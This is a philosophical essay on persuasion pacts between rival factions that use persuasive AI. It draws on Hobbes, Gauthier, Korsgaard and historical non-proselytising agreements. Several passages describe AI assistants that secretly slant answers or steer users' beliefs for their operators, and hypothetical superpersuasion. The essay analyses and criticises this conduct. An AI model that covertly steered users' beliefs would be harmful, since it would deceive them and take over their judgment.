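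Respect also involves listening. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* describes respect for someone's rationality as offering her reasons and pointing out her errors while staying open to learning from her. An AI advocate can concede points to Ingrid, but its owners chose its conclusion before the conversation began. If she raises a decisive objection, nobody in the growth faction changes their mind. The faction could have the AI report her objections to its leaders, but those reports would also show them which objections the next version needs to overcome.

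### Whose aims the listener's values follow

The second premise is false of some AI persuasion. In *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), the philosopher Robin McKenna imagines a chatbot that gives a woman many good arguments for lower taxes, especially on the very rich. She thinks about them and becomes less confident that the rich should pay more. McKenna sees nothing irrational in this, because the woman is responding to arguments she hadn't heard before. We also form most of our beliefs with other people's help, so nobody has values free of outside influence for a pact to protect.

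AI could make Ingrid a better judge. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes systems that express doubts, rebut arguments and suggest alternatives without trying to persuade the user of a decision. Using such a system wouldn't count as AI persuasion under the pact, since nobody has chosen what Ingrid should conclude. But an advocate for growth could do some of the same things if Ingrid asked.

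One way to tell whose judgment determined a belief is to ask whether the persuader could have instilled the opposite belief just as easily. A teacher can easily convince a child that 7 is a prime number but would struggle to convince him that it isn't, so his belief depends on the arithmetic. If an AI could have persuaded Ingrid to favor growth or preservation with equal ease, her view depends on the wishes of whoever was running the AI, even if she understood every reason it gave her.

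There is some evidence on how much truth helps a persuader when a question has a correct answer. In the final trials of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81 percent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 78 percent when arguing for a false one. Human persuaders succeeded 65 and 33 percent of the time, so truth helped them far more. In the first trials, truth helped the AI more than the humans (82 and 60 percent for the AI, 51 and 43 percent for the humans), so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion. An AI arguing for a false answer also has to say at least one false thing, which an honest advocate would not do.

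*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers what would happen if AI became far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. Finding an argument convincing would then be a much weaker reason to believe its conclusion. Sound arguments would lose credibility too, because listeners couldn't easily tell them from unsound ones.

In moral disputes, honesty may not be enough to prevent the problem. McKenna points out that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. An honest AI would therefore have many true points to make for either faction, and Ingrid's conclusion could depend on which faction's AI reached her. The second premise is quite plausible for a very persuasive AI that presents only one side, but much less so for one that helps her examine both.

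### When good arguments disrespect people

Philosophers have widely regarded rational persuasion as a respectful way to influence someone. George Tsai challenged this in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). In his main example, which Galley discusses in detail, Claire has been accepted by several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes, and has a month left to choose. Her father, Peter, thinks she will make the wrong decision. That same evening, he gives her income statistics, placement data and other information to get her to choose law. He isn't open to her changing his mind.

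Tsai thinks this is paternalistic even though Peter has given Claire good reasons. Peter acts because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence, and he lets her see this. He also intrudes before she has had a chance to think it through herself, which makes the decision less fully her own.

Unlike Peter, the growth faction wants to convert Ingrid for the sake of future people, not for her own good. But someone can intrude on another person without trying to help them. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, distinguishes the complaint that paternalism shows insulting distrust from the complaint that it intrudes on something the other person should control. Galley borrows an example of intrusion from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which someone at a talk is asking a question when a colleague interrupts and asks it for him, more eloquently. Even if she cares only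 about the quality of the discussion, she has taken over something that was his to do.

Tsai also observes that people usually resent institutions for limiting their choices, and friends or relatives for doubting their competence, partly because a relative's interference singles out one person. An AI campaign could provoke both kinds of resentment, because an institution runs it but the assistant addresses Ingrid individually. The campaign also lacks some of what Tsai thinks can excuse an interfering friend, such as mutual knowledge and trust. The assistant may know a great deal about Ingrid, but she knows almost nothing about the people who adjust its answers.

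Galley replies that what is wrong with Peter's behaviour is mostly how he goes about it. He could have mentioned one statistic that Claire might have missed, made clear that the decision was hers, and listened to her case for philosophy. He would still have doubted her judgment slightly, but so does anyone who tries to persuade someone. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, likewise holds that giving people arguments without manipulating them isn't paternalistic. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is because it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve what they know or believe. The growth faction might well claim to be improving Ingrid's knowledge or beliefs in this way. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that offering good arguments can be disrespectful, but says it is wrong when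 it goes against the person's will.

Galley's reply seems right about Peter, and it helps explain what is wrong with giving Ingrid forty facts the evening before a vote. If the growth faction's AI had offered her the same facts over the previous month, and given her time to answer, she would have had much less to complain about.

Marshall raises a problem that good manners can't solve. People often hold on to political beliefs for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends or thinking well of themselves. Suppose most of Ingrid's friends are preservationists and she met her husband at a rally. If the growth faction's AI ignores what she would lose by converting, it is insensitive. If it tells her that she believes in untouched planets only because her friends do, it is uncivil. If it works around these personal reasons without telling her, perhaps by introducing her to some likeable growth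 supporters first, it is manipulating her. A human canvasser might not notice her reasons, but an AI with access to her messages could be very good at working around them.

But Marshall is in favour of persuasion overall. He thinks these kinds of disrespect count against an attempt to persuade someone, but that other reasons can outweigh them, though the persuader may still owe an apology. His argument also applies to human campaigners. It gives the factions a good reason to keep an AI advocate from using information about Ingrid's marriage and friendships, but not to stop it from arguing altogether.

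### An expert debating a child

If a professor of ethics easily won a debate with a nine-year-old about settling other planets, many people would think she had done something slightly shameful, even if everything she said was true. They would be especially likely to think so if she wanted the child to sign a petition.

The difference in ability can't be the only problem, because a teacher who explains a proof about prime numbers to the same child is just as far ahead of him. But the teacher couldn't have proved the opposite, and the child will soon be able to check the proof himself. The professor chose her side in advance and could have won from either one, and the child couldn't tell whether her arguments had good replies. If she presented both sides and dropped the petition, the debate would become an ordinary lesson.

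The comparison with a child can also mislead. Tsai excludes young children from his discussion of paternalism because people don't usually regard them as fully autonomous. Ingrid is an adult, and a pact that shielded her from arguments as if she were a child would insult her. She is more like someone facing a skilled barrister, and the usual remedy is to give them a lawyer. An AI that checked the growth faction's arguments for her could help in a similar way, although she would then have to decide whether to trust it.

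The gap between people and current AI systems is also much smaller than the gap between a professor and a child. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was no more persuasive than coached debaters once it had to work at their pace. Few people would say a champion debater wrongs other adults just by arguing with them.

Superpersuasion could fail Korsgaard's test, which requires the other person to have some power over what happens, though it need not be as much as the persuader has. Ingrid normally has that power, since she can think about an argument and reject it. But if an AI could convince almost anyone of almost anything by choosing the right true statements, her thinking would make almost no difference to the result. The AI would then be using her as a means, even though everything it told her was true.

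Asking for her consent wouldn't fully solve this. Marshall imagines a man at a booth whose sign invites people to change his mind about the Moon landing. A skilled persuader systematically dismantles his worldview and ignores signs that this is devastating him. The man invited the argument, but he may not have realised what he could lose. So a gap in power can make honest persuasion wrong, but only if the gap is so wide that the listener's judgment hardly affects the outcome.

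### Members who want to hear the other side

Jonas has belonged to the preservation faction for years but has started to doubt its cause. His neighbour hasn't joined either faction. Both might want to hear the growth faction's best case from its AI, but neither had a say in the pact the leaders negotiated.

They could reasonably compare the leaders to a cartel. If two companies agree not to approach each other's customers, both save money on advertising, but the customers miss out on better offers. Jonas is more like one of the customers being divided up than a party to the agreement. The contest model included what the factions gain from a truce but left out the loss to a member who would have changed his mind for good reasons.

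McKenna cites John Stuart Mill's view that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. Korsgaard quotes Kant's claim that reason's verdict is always "simply the agreement of free citizens", each of whom must be free to object. If a faction's leaders decide which objections its members can hear, the members' agreement is worth less.

The comparison with a cartel is only partly fair. Companies usually have to offer customers something they prefer, whereas persuaders can win by any method that works. If two companies agreed to stop lying in their advertisements, their customers would have no reason to complain. Similarly, Jonas loses nothing he would want if the factions give up hidden steering, and he has a complaint only if they also give up honest argument.

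Unlimited persuasion might not serve him well either. McKenna worries that a few powerful actors will use AI to dominate the supply of arguments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people could resist AI persuasion so stubbornly that they don't take new ideas seriously enough. Jonas might listen with a more open mind if he knew the AI had to follow some rules.

The preservation faction could ask its members to vote on the pact, but a majority vote wouldn't remove Jonas's reason for wanting to hear the other side. His neighbour belongs to neither faction, so she wouldn't have a vote, and the pact could leave her worse off. Because it protects each faction's members from the other faction's AI, both factions might concentrate their campaigns on people like her.

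The consent rule already gives Jonas the right to consult the other side's AI, which would answer much of his complaint, but he may be afraid to use it. Marshall cites the legal scholar Dan Kahan's argument that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but can devastate that person's social life. Jonas would therefore need a private way to consult the AI, which would make compliance harder to check, and his leaders would have to promise not to punish him for using it. The growth faction would also have to keep an AI advocate available instead of shutting it down as part of the deal.

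People still can't ask about arguments they have never heard of. Each faction could publish a list of its strongest arguments, the same for everyone, and let people question its AI about them. This would also help with a problem raised by the philosopher Thomas Mitchell, who argues that choosing which people see which arguments can mislead them even when the communicator uses only rational persuasion. A public list wouldn't reach everyone, and some people would miss an argument that an AI could have picked out for them. That seems an acceptable loss if they remain free to look for it.

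### What the factions owe and what they can trade

Respect most clearly supports banning deception and exploiting people's weaknesses, and requiring an AI to disclose whom it works for and what it is trying to persuade people to believe. The growth faction should therefore stop using the leaning assistant even if no one offers anything in return.

The case for limiting speed and volume depends more on the circumstances. Flooding Ingrid with facts is disrespectful if it works because she has no time to check them. The growth faction could test this by asking whether it would be equally happy to send them a month earlier. But if she wants a long and detailed answer, refusing to give her one doesn't improve her judgment.

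Respect doesn't support judging persuasion by the conclusion the listener reaches, because on Korsgaard's account, someone who appeals honestly to another person's reason isn't responsible for what that person then decides. There is also no reason to protect only core values, since the growth faction would be using Ingrid just as much if it deceived her about facts about the ice caves as if it deceived her about why they matter.

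The pact goes further than respect requires when it bans uninvited arguments. If an AI brings Ingrid a sound argument, says whom it works for, and stops when she asks, it hasn't obviously wronged her, at least while its abilities remain close to those of a skilled human. A faction that gives up this option is making a concession and can fairly ask for something in return.

In other ways, respect requires more than the pact does. Respect protects Jonas's neighbour as well as the members of each faction, and it applies to human campaigners as well as AI. It also limits what a faction can do to its own members. If the preservation faction secretly uses an assistant to keep Ingrid loyal, it wrongs her just as the growth faction would by secretly converting her. The leaders have little reason to put this limit in a pact, since both might want to keep their own members by the same means.

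These duties also affect which truce terms are fair. Suppose the growth faction's AI is three times as effective as its rival's when it uses every available method, but only 1.5 times as effective when it argues honestly. In the contest model where persuasion uses up resources, the growth faction keeps about 56 percent of the value at stake if it uses every method, and 36 percent if it is honest. An even truce would give it 50 percent, which is less than 56, so it will want compensation. But if it already owes preservationists honesty, the fair comparison is with 36 percent, and an even truce leaves it better off without compensation. A growth faction that rejects this duty will still compare any truce with the 56 percent it could get by using every method.

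## Whether the duty holds if the other side does not keep it

Suppose the factions sign a pact and the growth faction keeps it. It retires the assistant that leaned towards growth, and its AI stops approaching preservationists who haven't asked to hear from it. A year later it discovers that the preservation faction never complied. Omar, a growth supporter, has relied on an assistant run by an ally of the preservation faction, and its answers have been slanted all along. May the growth faction now bring back the assistant it retired and use it on Ingrid?

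That depends on what made restraint a duty in the first place. There are three possibilities:

- Unconditional duty: each faction owes restraint whatever the other does.
- Reciprocal duty: each owes it only while the other holds back too.
- Agreed duty: neither owes it until they have promised.

If the duty is unconditional, the assistant stays off, because what happened to Omar doesn't change what the assistant would do to Ingrid. If it is reciprocal, the growth faction may switch the assistant on once it can no longer count on its rival. If it comes only from agreement, the preservation faction has broken its promise, and a breach that serious would normally release the growth faction from its own.

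The reciprocal and agreed duties lead to the same conclusion here, but not for the period before the pact. If the preservation faction had already been holding back voluntarily, a reciprocal duty would have required the growth faction to do the same, while an agreed duty would not have.

### Restraint when others can be relied on

The best-known case for a reciprocal duty comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes lists rules that reason recommends for the sake of peace, such as keeping promises. In chapter 15 he says these rules always bind us inwardly, so we must want people to follow them, but they bind us in action only when we can rely on others to follow them too. A man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin.

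This excuse has limits. Hobbes adds that anyone who breaks the rules despite good assurance that others will follow them is seeking war. That describes the preservation faction if it knew that its rival was keeping the pact. The growth faction must still want a truce and accept one when it can do so safely.

Hobbes also limits the reasons for backing out. Where no higher power can enforce a promise, reasonable suspicion cancels it, but only if the suspicion comes from something new. The growth faction knew when it signed that it couldn't inspect private conversations, so it can't use that as an excuse, though it can cite a year of Omar's transcripts. It couldn't cite the preservation faction's record of cheating other people, because Hobbes thinks a fault that is enough to cancel a promise should have been enough to stop anyone from making it.

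The main objection to a reciprocal duty, one that binds each side only while the other keeps it, is that each side decides for itself whether its fears are justified. Because hidden persuasion is easy to suspect and hard to disprove, two factions that both wanted a truce could each find a new cause for alarm every month, and the duty would almost never bind either of them.

Hobbes also supports the agreed duty. He defines injustice as failing to perform a covenant, so where there is no covenant, "no action can be unjust". He distinguishes injury, which you can do only to someone you have a covenant with, from damage, which you can do to anyone. If a master tells a servant to give money to a stranger and the servant doesn't, the servant injures the master but only damages the stranger.

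By this reasoning, the slanted assistant wronged the growth faction's leaders, who signed the pact, but harmed Omar without wronging him. Yet somebody else was arranging Omar's beliefs, and an account that gives him no complaint of his own misses most of what was wrong. One could reply that the leaders signed on his behalf. That still leaves out people like Jonas's neighbour, who belongs to neither faction and whom both could manipulate without breaking any promise. This seems to me a decisive objection to the view that factions owe restraint only by agreement.

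### Cooperating with those who cooperate

Hobbes imagines a "fool" who asks why he shouldn't break a promise whenever doing so benefits him, especially if the gain would put him beyond the reach of other people's power. Hobbes answers that everyone needs allies, and that a known promise-breaker can keep his only if they misjudge him, which he can't count on. This answer has little force against a faction that hopes to win one decisive vote by a method few of its targets would notice.

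In *The Incompleat Egoist*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1983) claims that when people can gain by cooperating, a rational person will act on a moral principle, "provided he or she expected others to do likewise". His argument is addressed to egoists, but he defines egoists as people whose aims don't depend on other people's aims, even if their own aims are unselfish. This definition covers value factions, including the growth faction, which cares about trillions of future people.

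Gauthier thinks egoism works when the world doesn't respond to your choices, as when a shopper faces fixed prices, but fails when people respond to each other. The contest model with equally good AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Each faction does better by persuading, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 25 percent of the value at stake instead of the 50 percent it would keep under a truce.

Gauthier's solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who is "conditionally disposed to co-operate" (quoted in MacIntosh, *Two Gauthiers?*, 1989). She does her part in a fair scheme when she expects to benefit from it, even if she would gain more by cheating, but not with people she recognises as cheats. Because others can partly tell what she is like, they offer her deals that they wouldn't offer a cheat.

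To see how accurately the factions must recognise honesty, suppose the growth faction has this disposition and the preservation faction is deciding whether to adopt it. If the preservation faction is honest, its rival recognises this with probability *p* and they keep a truce. Otherwise they fight. Its expected payoff is 25 + 25*p*. If it is dishonest, its rival mistakes it for honest with probability *q*, and it then takes nearly 100. Its expected payoff is about 25 + 75*q*. Honesty therefore gives the higher payoff only if *p* is more than three times *q*. For example, if the growth faction recognises an honest partner nine times in ten, it must mistake a dishonest one for honest fewer than three times in ten.

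Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may work only for one person joining a population that follows simple rules. The same problem affects this calculation, which treats the growth faction's disposition as fixed when in reality both factions are choosing.

MacIntosh points out that a party gains by dropping the disposition to cooperate once the other side has done its part. If the growth faction has already deleted its persuasion system, the preservation faction gains nothing more from being trustworthy. Gauthier could say that the disposition is permanent, but then someone who has it seems to have arranged to be forced to cooperate. Or she may have come to prefer cooperation, but then she is doing what she wants and isn't constraining herself. MacIntosh favours this second reading. Factions might not care which reading is right as long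 as the truce holds. But a preference for keeping agreements is itself a conviction, and a persuasive AI might talk people out of it.

A deeper problem is that Gauthier's argument gives the growth faction no reason that has to do with Ingrid herself. On his account, it should leave her alone because her own faction has something to offer in return. If preservationists were too few and too weak to matter, the growth faction would owe them nothing, even though they would be the easiest people to manipulate.

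### What a cheat cannot forfeit

Following Kant, Korsgaard holds that we owe it to people to treat them as reasoners, and that they cannot forfeit that claim. The duty to Ingrid would therefore hold even if she had helped to deceive Omar.

Korsgaard accepts that the ideal of never using another person's reason as a tool can leave decent people powerless. Kant held that you mustn't lie even to a murderer who comes to your door asking where your friend is. Korsgaard proposes a theory with two levels. In ordinary life, we should follow the ideal. When we are dealing with evil, the ideal becomes a goal to work towards, and a looser test applies, under which we may do only what others in the same circumstances could also do. Lying to the murderer passes this test because he assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so the lie would still work if everyone told it.

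This allows the growth faction to mislead the people who run Omar's assistant in order to stop them, but not to turn its own assistant on Ingrid. She has deceived nobody, so deceiving her isn't self-defence. Korsgaard permits us to resist a deceiver because of his methods, so we can't lie to people merely because we think their purposes are bad. The growth faction may believe that preservation would mean trillions fewer lives, but that belief doesn't entitle it to deceive anyone.

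Lying is seldom the best reply, even to a deceiver. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give money to. If you see through him, she thinks you should tell him so. She also suggests that kicking the murderer off the porch would be cleaner than lying to him, if you could do it without seriously hurting him. Similarly, the growth faction should expose the slanted assistant, block it if exposure fails, and mislead its operators only if nothing else works.

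*Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes this reading of Kant, arguing that the looser test also commits him to his strict view of lying, which would leave no second level to fall back on. In practice, two suspicious factions could each sincerely believe that the other deceived first, so the permission to deceive deceivers would be much safer if it required evidence that a neutral person would accept.

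The main objection to an unconditional duty is that the faction that keeps it may lose influence over the future to the one that doesn't. But the duty rules out only dishonest methods, so the faction can still respond with honest persuasion. Suppose the two AI systems are equally capable, and honest persuasion is half as effective as using every available method. If the growth faction answers a cheating rival honestly, it gets a third of the influence in the contest model and keeps 11 percent of the value at stake, after subtracting the resources it puts into persuasion. It would keep 25 percent if it also used every available method, and almost nothing if it didn't respond.

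It therefore loses 14 percent by being honest, which is a large but not ruinous loss. Honesty may also reduce effectiveness by less than the assumed half, since manipulative tactics made no significant difference to political persuasion in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues.

### Being nice without a duty

A faction that rejects all these arguments might still hold back out of prudence. In *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik recommends helping people with other values when you give up little by doing so, and not seriously harming their cause for a small gain, unless they prove uncooperative. He thinks this makes sense even if you don't care about their values.

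His example is a fair where fans of two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, both have booths. An hour spent organising the fair brings each side 10 sign-ups, while an hour spent on a side's own booth brings that side 15 and its rival none. Each side counts a sign-up for its rival as half a loss, so it values an hour of organising at 10 − 5 = 5 and an hour on its booth at 15. If both sides therefore spend an hour on their booths, each ends up with 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, whereas each would have had 20 − 10 = 10 if both had helped organise the fair.

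The calculation changes because the fair will probably happen again next year. People remember favours and grudges, reputations spread, and each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that protects everyone. These reasons support reciprocal restraint. Tomasik says to stop being nice to a group that is plainly exploiting you and to start again when it cooperates.

His argument is weakest just before an irreversible decision about the future, because the two sides may have no later dealings with each other. Caspar Oesterheld, writing about this kind of one-off choice, discusses the idea that if you cooperate, someone who reasons as you do probably will too. He doubts that most people are similar enough for this to help much.

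Two of Tomasik's points still count against switching the assistant back on. He opposes cheating in secret, because one slip could ruin your reputation, and he says that a group that stops cooperating shouldn't go out of its way to hide it. But an assistant that leans towards one side works only if the lean is hidden. He also says that other people's moral views are some evidence of what you would believe if you were wiser and better informed. If the growth faction steers preservationists towards its own view, the fact that they come to share it is no longer evidence that the view is right.

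### Paying for what is already owed

If the duty of restraint is unconditional, the growth faction seems to have no right to anything it asks for in return for not deceiving people. It is in the position of a man who demands £20 not to hit you. Paying him may be sensible if he is likely to hit you, but he has no right to the money, because he is selling you something that was already yours. A promise wouldn't add much to the duty either. Hobbes says of people who vow to do what the law of nature already commands that "it is not the vow, but the law that binds them".

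If factions owe each other restraint only because they agreed to it, there is no puzzle about what a pact adds, because each faction starts out free to use AI persuasion and gives up that freedom. Hobbes thought that even a promise to pay a thief binds you until the civil law releases you. Anyone who thinks the factions already owe each other some restraint can explain what a pact could add in three ways.

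A pact could add assurance even if the factions already owe each other this duty. Two neighbours who already have a duty not to break into each other's homes may still split the cost of a street lamp, without either paying the other to be honest. Likewise, the factions could share the cost of inspections and then spend less on protecting their own members. Assurance matters more if the duty is reciprocal, because each side is then bound to show restraint only once it can rely on the other. But a bare promise gives little assurance, so the pact would need some way to check compliance.

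A pact could also make a vague line precise. Drivers have a duty not to endanger each other, but that duty doesn't determine which side of the road they should use. Similarly, respect requires an AI to give Ingrid time to check what it tells her, but it doesn't determine whether a reply may run to 50 words or 300. If the factions sincerely disagree, with the growth faction thinking 300 is fair and the preservation faction 50, they might settle on 150. Each makes a real concession by giving up the right to act on its own reading of the duty. They will also need somebody to settle disputes about the line, and Hobbes insists that this can't be either party or anyone who stands to gain from one side's victory.

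This explanation covers only the unclear cases. Nobody needs a pact to learn that the leaning assistant is wrong.

Third, the pact may cover persuasion that is permissible but leaves both sides worse off, such as rival campaigns of honest but unsolicited arguments. Giving up such persuasion is an ordinary trade, like the one between Rebecca and Christopher.

So a pact can contain both duties, which the factions can only reassure each other they will keep, and concessions, which they can trade. This answers much of the question about Omar. When the preservation faction cheats, the growth faction may take back its concessions. It can send honest arguments to people who haven't asked for them and return to its own fair reading of the vague rules. It still may not deceive Ingrid, because it never had a right to deceive her that it could trade away.

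### Replying to a campaign

Counter-persuasion ranges from telling Omar what his assistant has been doing to deceiving Ingrid in return. The three kinds of duty allow different replies:

| Reply | Unconditional duty | Reciprocal duty | Agreed duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning your own members | Allowed if true | Allowed | Allowed unless the pact forbids it |
| Rebutting in public | Allowed if honest | Allowed | Allowed unless the pact forbids it |
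| Winning back converts | Allowed if open and honest | Allowed, perhaps by the rival's methods | Allowed by any means once the breach ends the pact |
| Retaliating in kind | Forbidden | Allowed until the rival stops | Allowed once the breach ends the pact |

A warning gives Omar back some of the control that the assistant took from him. It should be specific, such as "This assistant favours preservation, and here are the answers it slanted", so that he can judge for himself. A general attack such as "Preservationists are liars" makes him less likely to listen to any of them, including those who are right about something. Leaders who want to keep their members will be tempted to make such attacks, which an unconditional duty of honesty forbids.

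Public rebuttal is the easiest reply to defend because everyone sees the same argument, the preservation faction can answer it, and people in both factions may learn something. Hobbes would add that the rebuttal must not show hatred or contempt for anyone. His rules forbid showing either, because most people would rather fight than put up with it.

Winning back converts is harder. Suppose Omar joins the preservation faction after a year with the assistant. A pact that bars each side's AI from approaching the other's members would now stop the growth faction's AI from approaching him, so the preservation faction would keep a member it gained by cheating. The pact could allow the wronged faction to send everyone affected by a breach one open message that explains what happened and offers a conversation. That might not win many of them back, since few of the e-book shoppers changed their minds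 when they learned about the steering.

The growth faction might therefore be tempted to steer Omar back in secret and say that it was only undoing the damage. But he may have reasons of his own by then. He may have read preservationist books, or spent a month in a desert and found that he cared about it. A second hidden campaign would manipulate him again and treat his judgment as something for the two factions to fight over.

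Retaliation in kind would also affect the wrong people. A few preservationist leaders broke the pact, perhaps without telling anyone, but a campaign of hidden steering would reach a million preservationists. One of them, Ingrid, signed nothing and broke no promise. On a reciprocal view, she may even have kept her side of the bargain, since she has never manipulated anyone. The growth faction could justify retaliating against her only by treating reciprocity as a relation between whole factions, in which each member answers for what the leaders do.

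Ingrid donates to her faction and benefits from its cheating, and if she knew about the campaign and supported it, she shares some of the blame. That might justify asking her to give up what her faction gained, but it doesn't seem to justify deceiving her about ice caves.

Even Hobbes, who allows the growth faction to defend itself, sets limits on revenge. He says it should aim at "the greatness of the good to follow" and not at repaying past wrongs, and that we should pardon people who repent and give security for the future. The growth faction can respond in ways that meet this standard and mainly affect those responsible. It can publish the transcripts, block the assistant, stop any payments it owes under the pact, and demand that the preservation faction's leaders give up influence they won by cheating. If those leaders can show that they have stopped, the growth faction should return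 to the truce.

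## Earlier agreements not to win over the other side's people

Long before AI, rivals promised not to try to win over each other's people. Protestant missionaries divided up countries among themselves, and governments promised to restrain their propaganda. More recently, political parties have agreed to limits on AI in their campaigns. The promises that the growth and preservation factions are considering would face many of the same difficulties.

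### Churches that gave up seeking each other's members

In the 19th century, Protestant missions began making comity agreements, which gave each denomination its own territory. A draft encyclopedia entry, *Comity (faith groups)*, adds that the missions agreed not to interfere with each other's converts. They wanted to avoid duplicated work and competition, and to spare people a confusing choice between versions of the same gospel. Each mission could preach as much as it liked in its own area. Missionary conferences discussed how to handle disputes, and one at Madras in 1902 passed resolutions about appointing an arbitration board.

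The comity system lasted for decades, but the missions had abandoned it by the mid-20th century. Southern Nazarene University's *Comity or collaboration?* says it encouraged "empire mentalities" and restricted believers' choices. In an example from the Church of the Nazarene's *Mission briefing*, a Baptist family that moved to another city would probably have had to become Episcopalian. Both accounts are short and come from a church that now prefers collaboration, so they are better evidence of what people disliked about comity than of why it ended.

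Catholic and Orthodox representatives made a different kind of promise in 1993 at Balamand, Lebanon. After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, the Eastern Catholic churches, which follow Eastern traditions but accept the pope's authority, began operating openly again. Many Orthodox Christians saw these churches as a means of drawing believers away to Rome, a method they called uniatism, and asked that the official Catholic-Orthodox dialogue deal with this before anything else. *Balamand and Beyond*, published by the Catholic aid agency CNEWA, explains that the Catholics had to agree if they wanted the dialogue to continue.

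In *Uniatism, Method of Union of the Past* (1993), a joint Catholic-Orthodox commission declared that Catholic pastoral work no longer aimed at "having the faithful of one Church pass over to the other". The commission hoped that, in return, the Orthodox churches that had suspended their participation in the dialogue would rejoin it. This looks a lot like a moral trade, although the commission could only recommend its rules to the churches.

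Under the rules, Catholics may not attract Orthodox believers with promises of education or material benefits, and Catholic bishops should consult their Orthodox counterparts before setting up new structures in traditionally Orthodox regions. Joint local commissions deal with complaints and pass on the ones they can't resolve. The Eastern Catholic churches keep their right to exist and to serve their own members, and individuals may still choose which church to belong to.

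Six Orthodox churches, including those of Greece, Serbia and Bulgaria, were absent from the meeting. The commission didn't hold another full session until 2000, when the two sides still disagreed about the Eastern Catholic churches. But Pope Francis and Patriarch Kirill of Moscow returned to the subject in their 2016 joint declaration, so the principle has lasted much better than the talks it was meant to rescue.

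Both religious agreements required the two sides to give up less than the factions would. A Methodist missionary could believe that a Presbyterian convert was saved, and at Balamand the Catholic and Orthodox sides recognised each other as "Sister Churches" and gave up the idea that only one of them could offer salvation. A Catholic who believes this loses little by not trying to convert her Orthodox neighbour, but a growth supporter who thinks that every new preservationist makes trillions of happy lives less likely would give up far more by making a similar agreement.

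### Governments that promised to stop propaganda

The United States refused to recognise the Soviet government for 16 years, partly because it feared communist agitation at home. When the two governments arranged exploratory talks in October 1933, American officials stressed that the talks did not amount to recognition, according to the US State Department's *List of Papers*. Recognition came on 16 November, along with letters between President Franklin Roosevelt and the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov.

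In the letters of Roosevelt and Litvinov (1933), the Soviet government promised not to interfere in American internal affairs. It would refrain from propaganda aimed at changing the American political or social order by force, restrain every organisation under its "direct or indirect control", including any that it funded, and keep groups with such aims from operating on Soviet territory. Roosevelt made the same commitments, within the limits of his constitutional powers. The agreement arguably still allowed peaceful argument for communism, but the Soviet side also promised to avoid any act liable to injure American "tranquillity", a term that could cover such argument too.

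The letters didn't mention the Communist International, the Moscow-based organisation that directed communist parties abroad, or appoint anyone to judge breaches. In the summer of 1935 the International held a congress in Moscow with American communists present, and the United States formally protested. The Soviet government replied that it had taken on no obligations concerning the International. The two countries kept the diplomatic relations they had agreed to, but less than two years after the promise about propaganda was made, they were openly disputing it.

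The *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936) was a broader agreement, for radio, made through the League of Nations. Member governments agreed to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited war or incited people in another member country to disorder. They also agreed to stop broadcasts that harmed international understanding through statements the broadcaster knew or should have known were false, and to correct false statements already broadcast. A government could still broadcast accurate but unwelcome facts to its neighbours' citizens. If negotiation failed, disputes could go to arbitration or an international court, so this was the only one of the older agreements with a judge neither side controlled.

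The governments most likely to break the convention did not join it. Germany and Japan stayed out. Italy withdrew its delegation just before the signing and Hungary withheld its signature, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The Soviet Union signed, but declared that the convention created no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations. In line with the reciprocal view of duty, the Soviet Union also reserved any right it had to answer improper broadcasts with reciprocal measures until a dispute was settled.

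The convention came into force in April 1938. Grandin (1939) observed in *The Political Use of the Radio* that broadcasting often served to incite hatred and dominate the public mind instead of enlightening it.

The convention survived the war and was still gaining and losing members in the 1980s. Members were supposed to give a year's notice before leaving, but a 1984 United Nations notice lists France's departure as taking effect on the day its letter arrived. A 1985 notice lists Czechoslovakia as joining, with a reservation about the article on settling disputes. A notice period would give each faction time to prepare its members for the other's AI, but only if neither could skip it.

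### Parties and AI in election campaigns

Political parties have promised to give up certain methods of persuasion, mostly misleading pictures, video and audio. They can hardly promise not to win over each other's voters, since that is the point of an election.

Five Swiss parties signed a code in September 2023, four weeks before a federal election. Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections* reports that they agreed to declare any use of AI in posters and advertisements, and not to use it in "negative" campaigns against opponents. The Radical-Liberals, who had put out an AI-generated poster that July, refused to sign. They called the ban on AI in negative campaigns absurd because Photoshop can produce the same images, but they promised separately not to misuse AI, for instance to make deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people). The Swiss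 People's Party, the country's largest, made no promise. Its general secretary thought it was too unclear what counted as negative campaigning, and that anyone who used AI crudely would get caught and suffer for it.

International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) was longer and had more signatories, with ten European parties and seven national ones. They promised not to make deceptive fakes of candidates, not to use bots to manipulate opinion, and to use AI-generated content only when it was clearly labelled. The code was voluntary and had no penalties, though the signatories agreed to cooperate with independent observers and to hold a review after the election.

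Identity and Democracy, an alliance of far-right parties, signed the code in April and broke its labelling rule almost at once. The news agency dpa noted that the alliance did not take full part in the signing ceremony. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) found dozens of AI-generated images in the alliance's campaigns, many of them about migrants, and only one with a label. Some dated from the previous autumn, before the code existed, so not all of them were breaches. But the alliance kept using unlabelled images after signing, and DFRLab could not say whether it would face any consequences.

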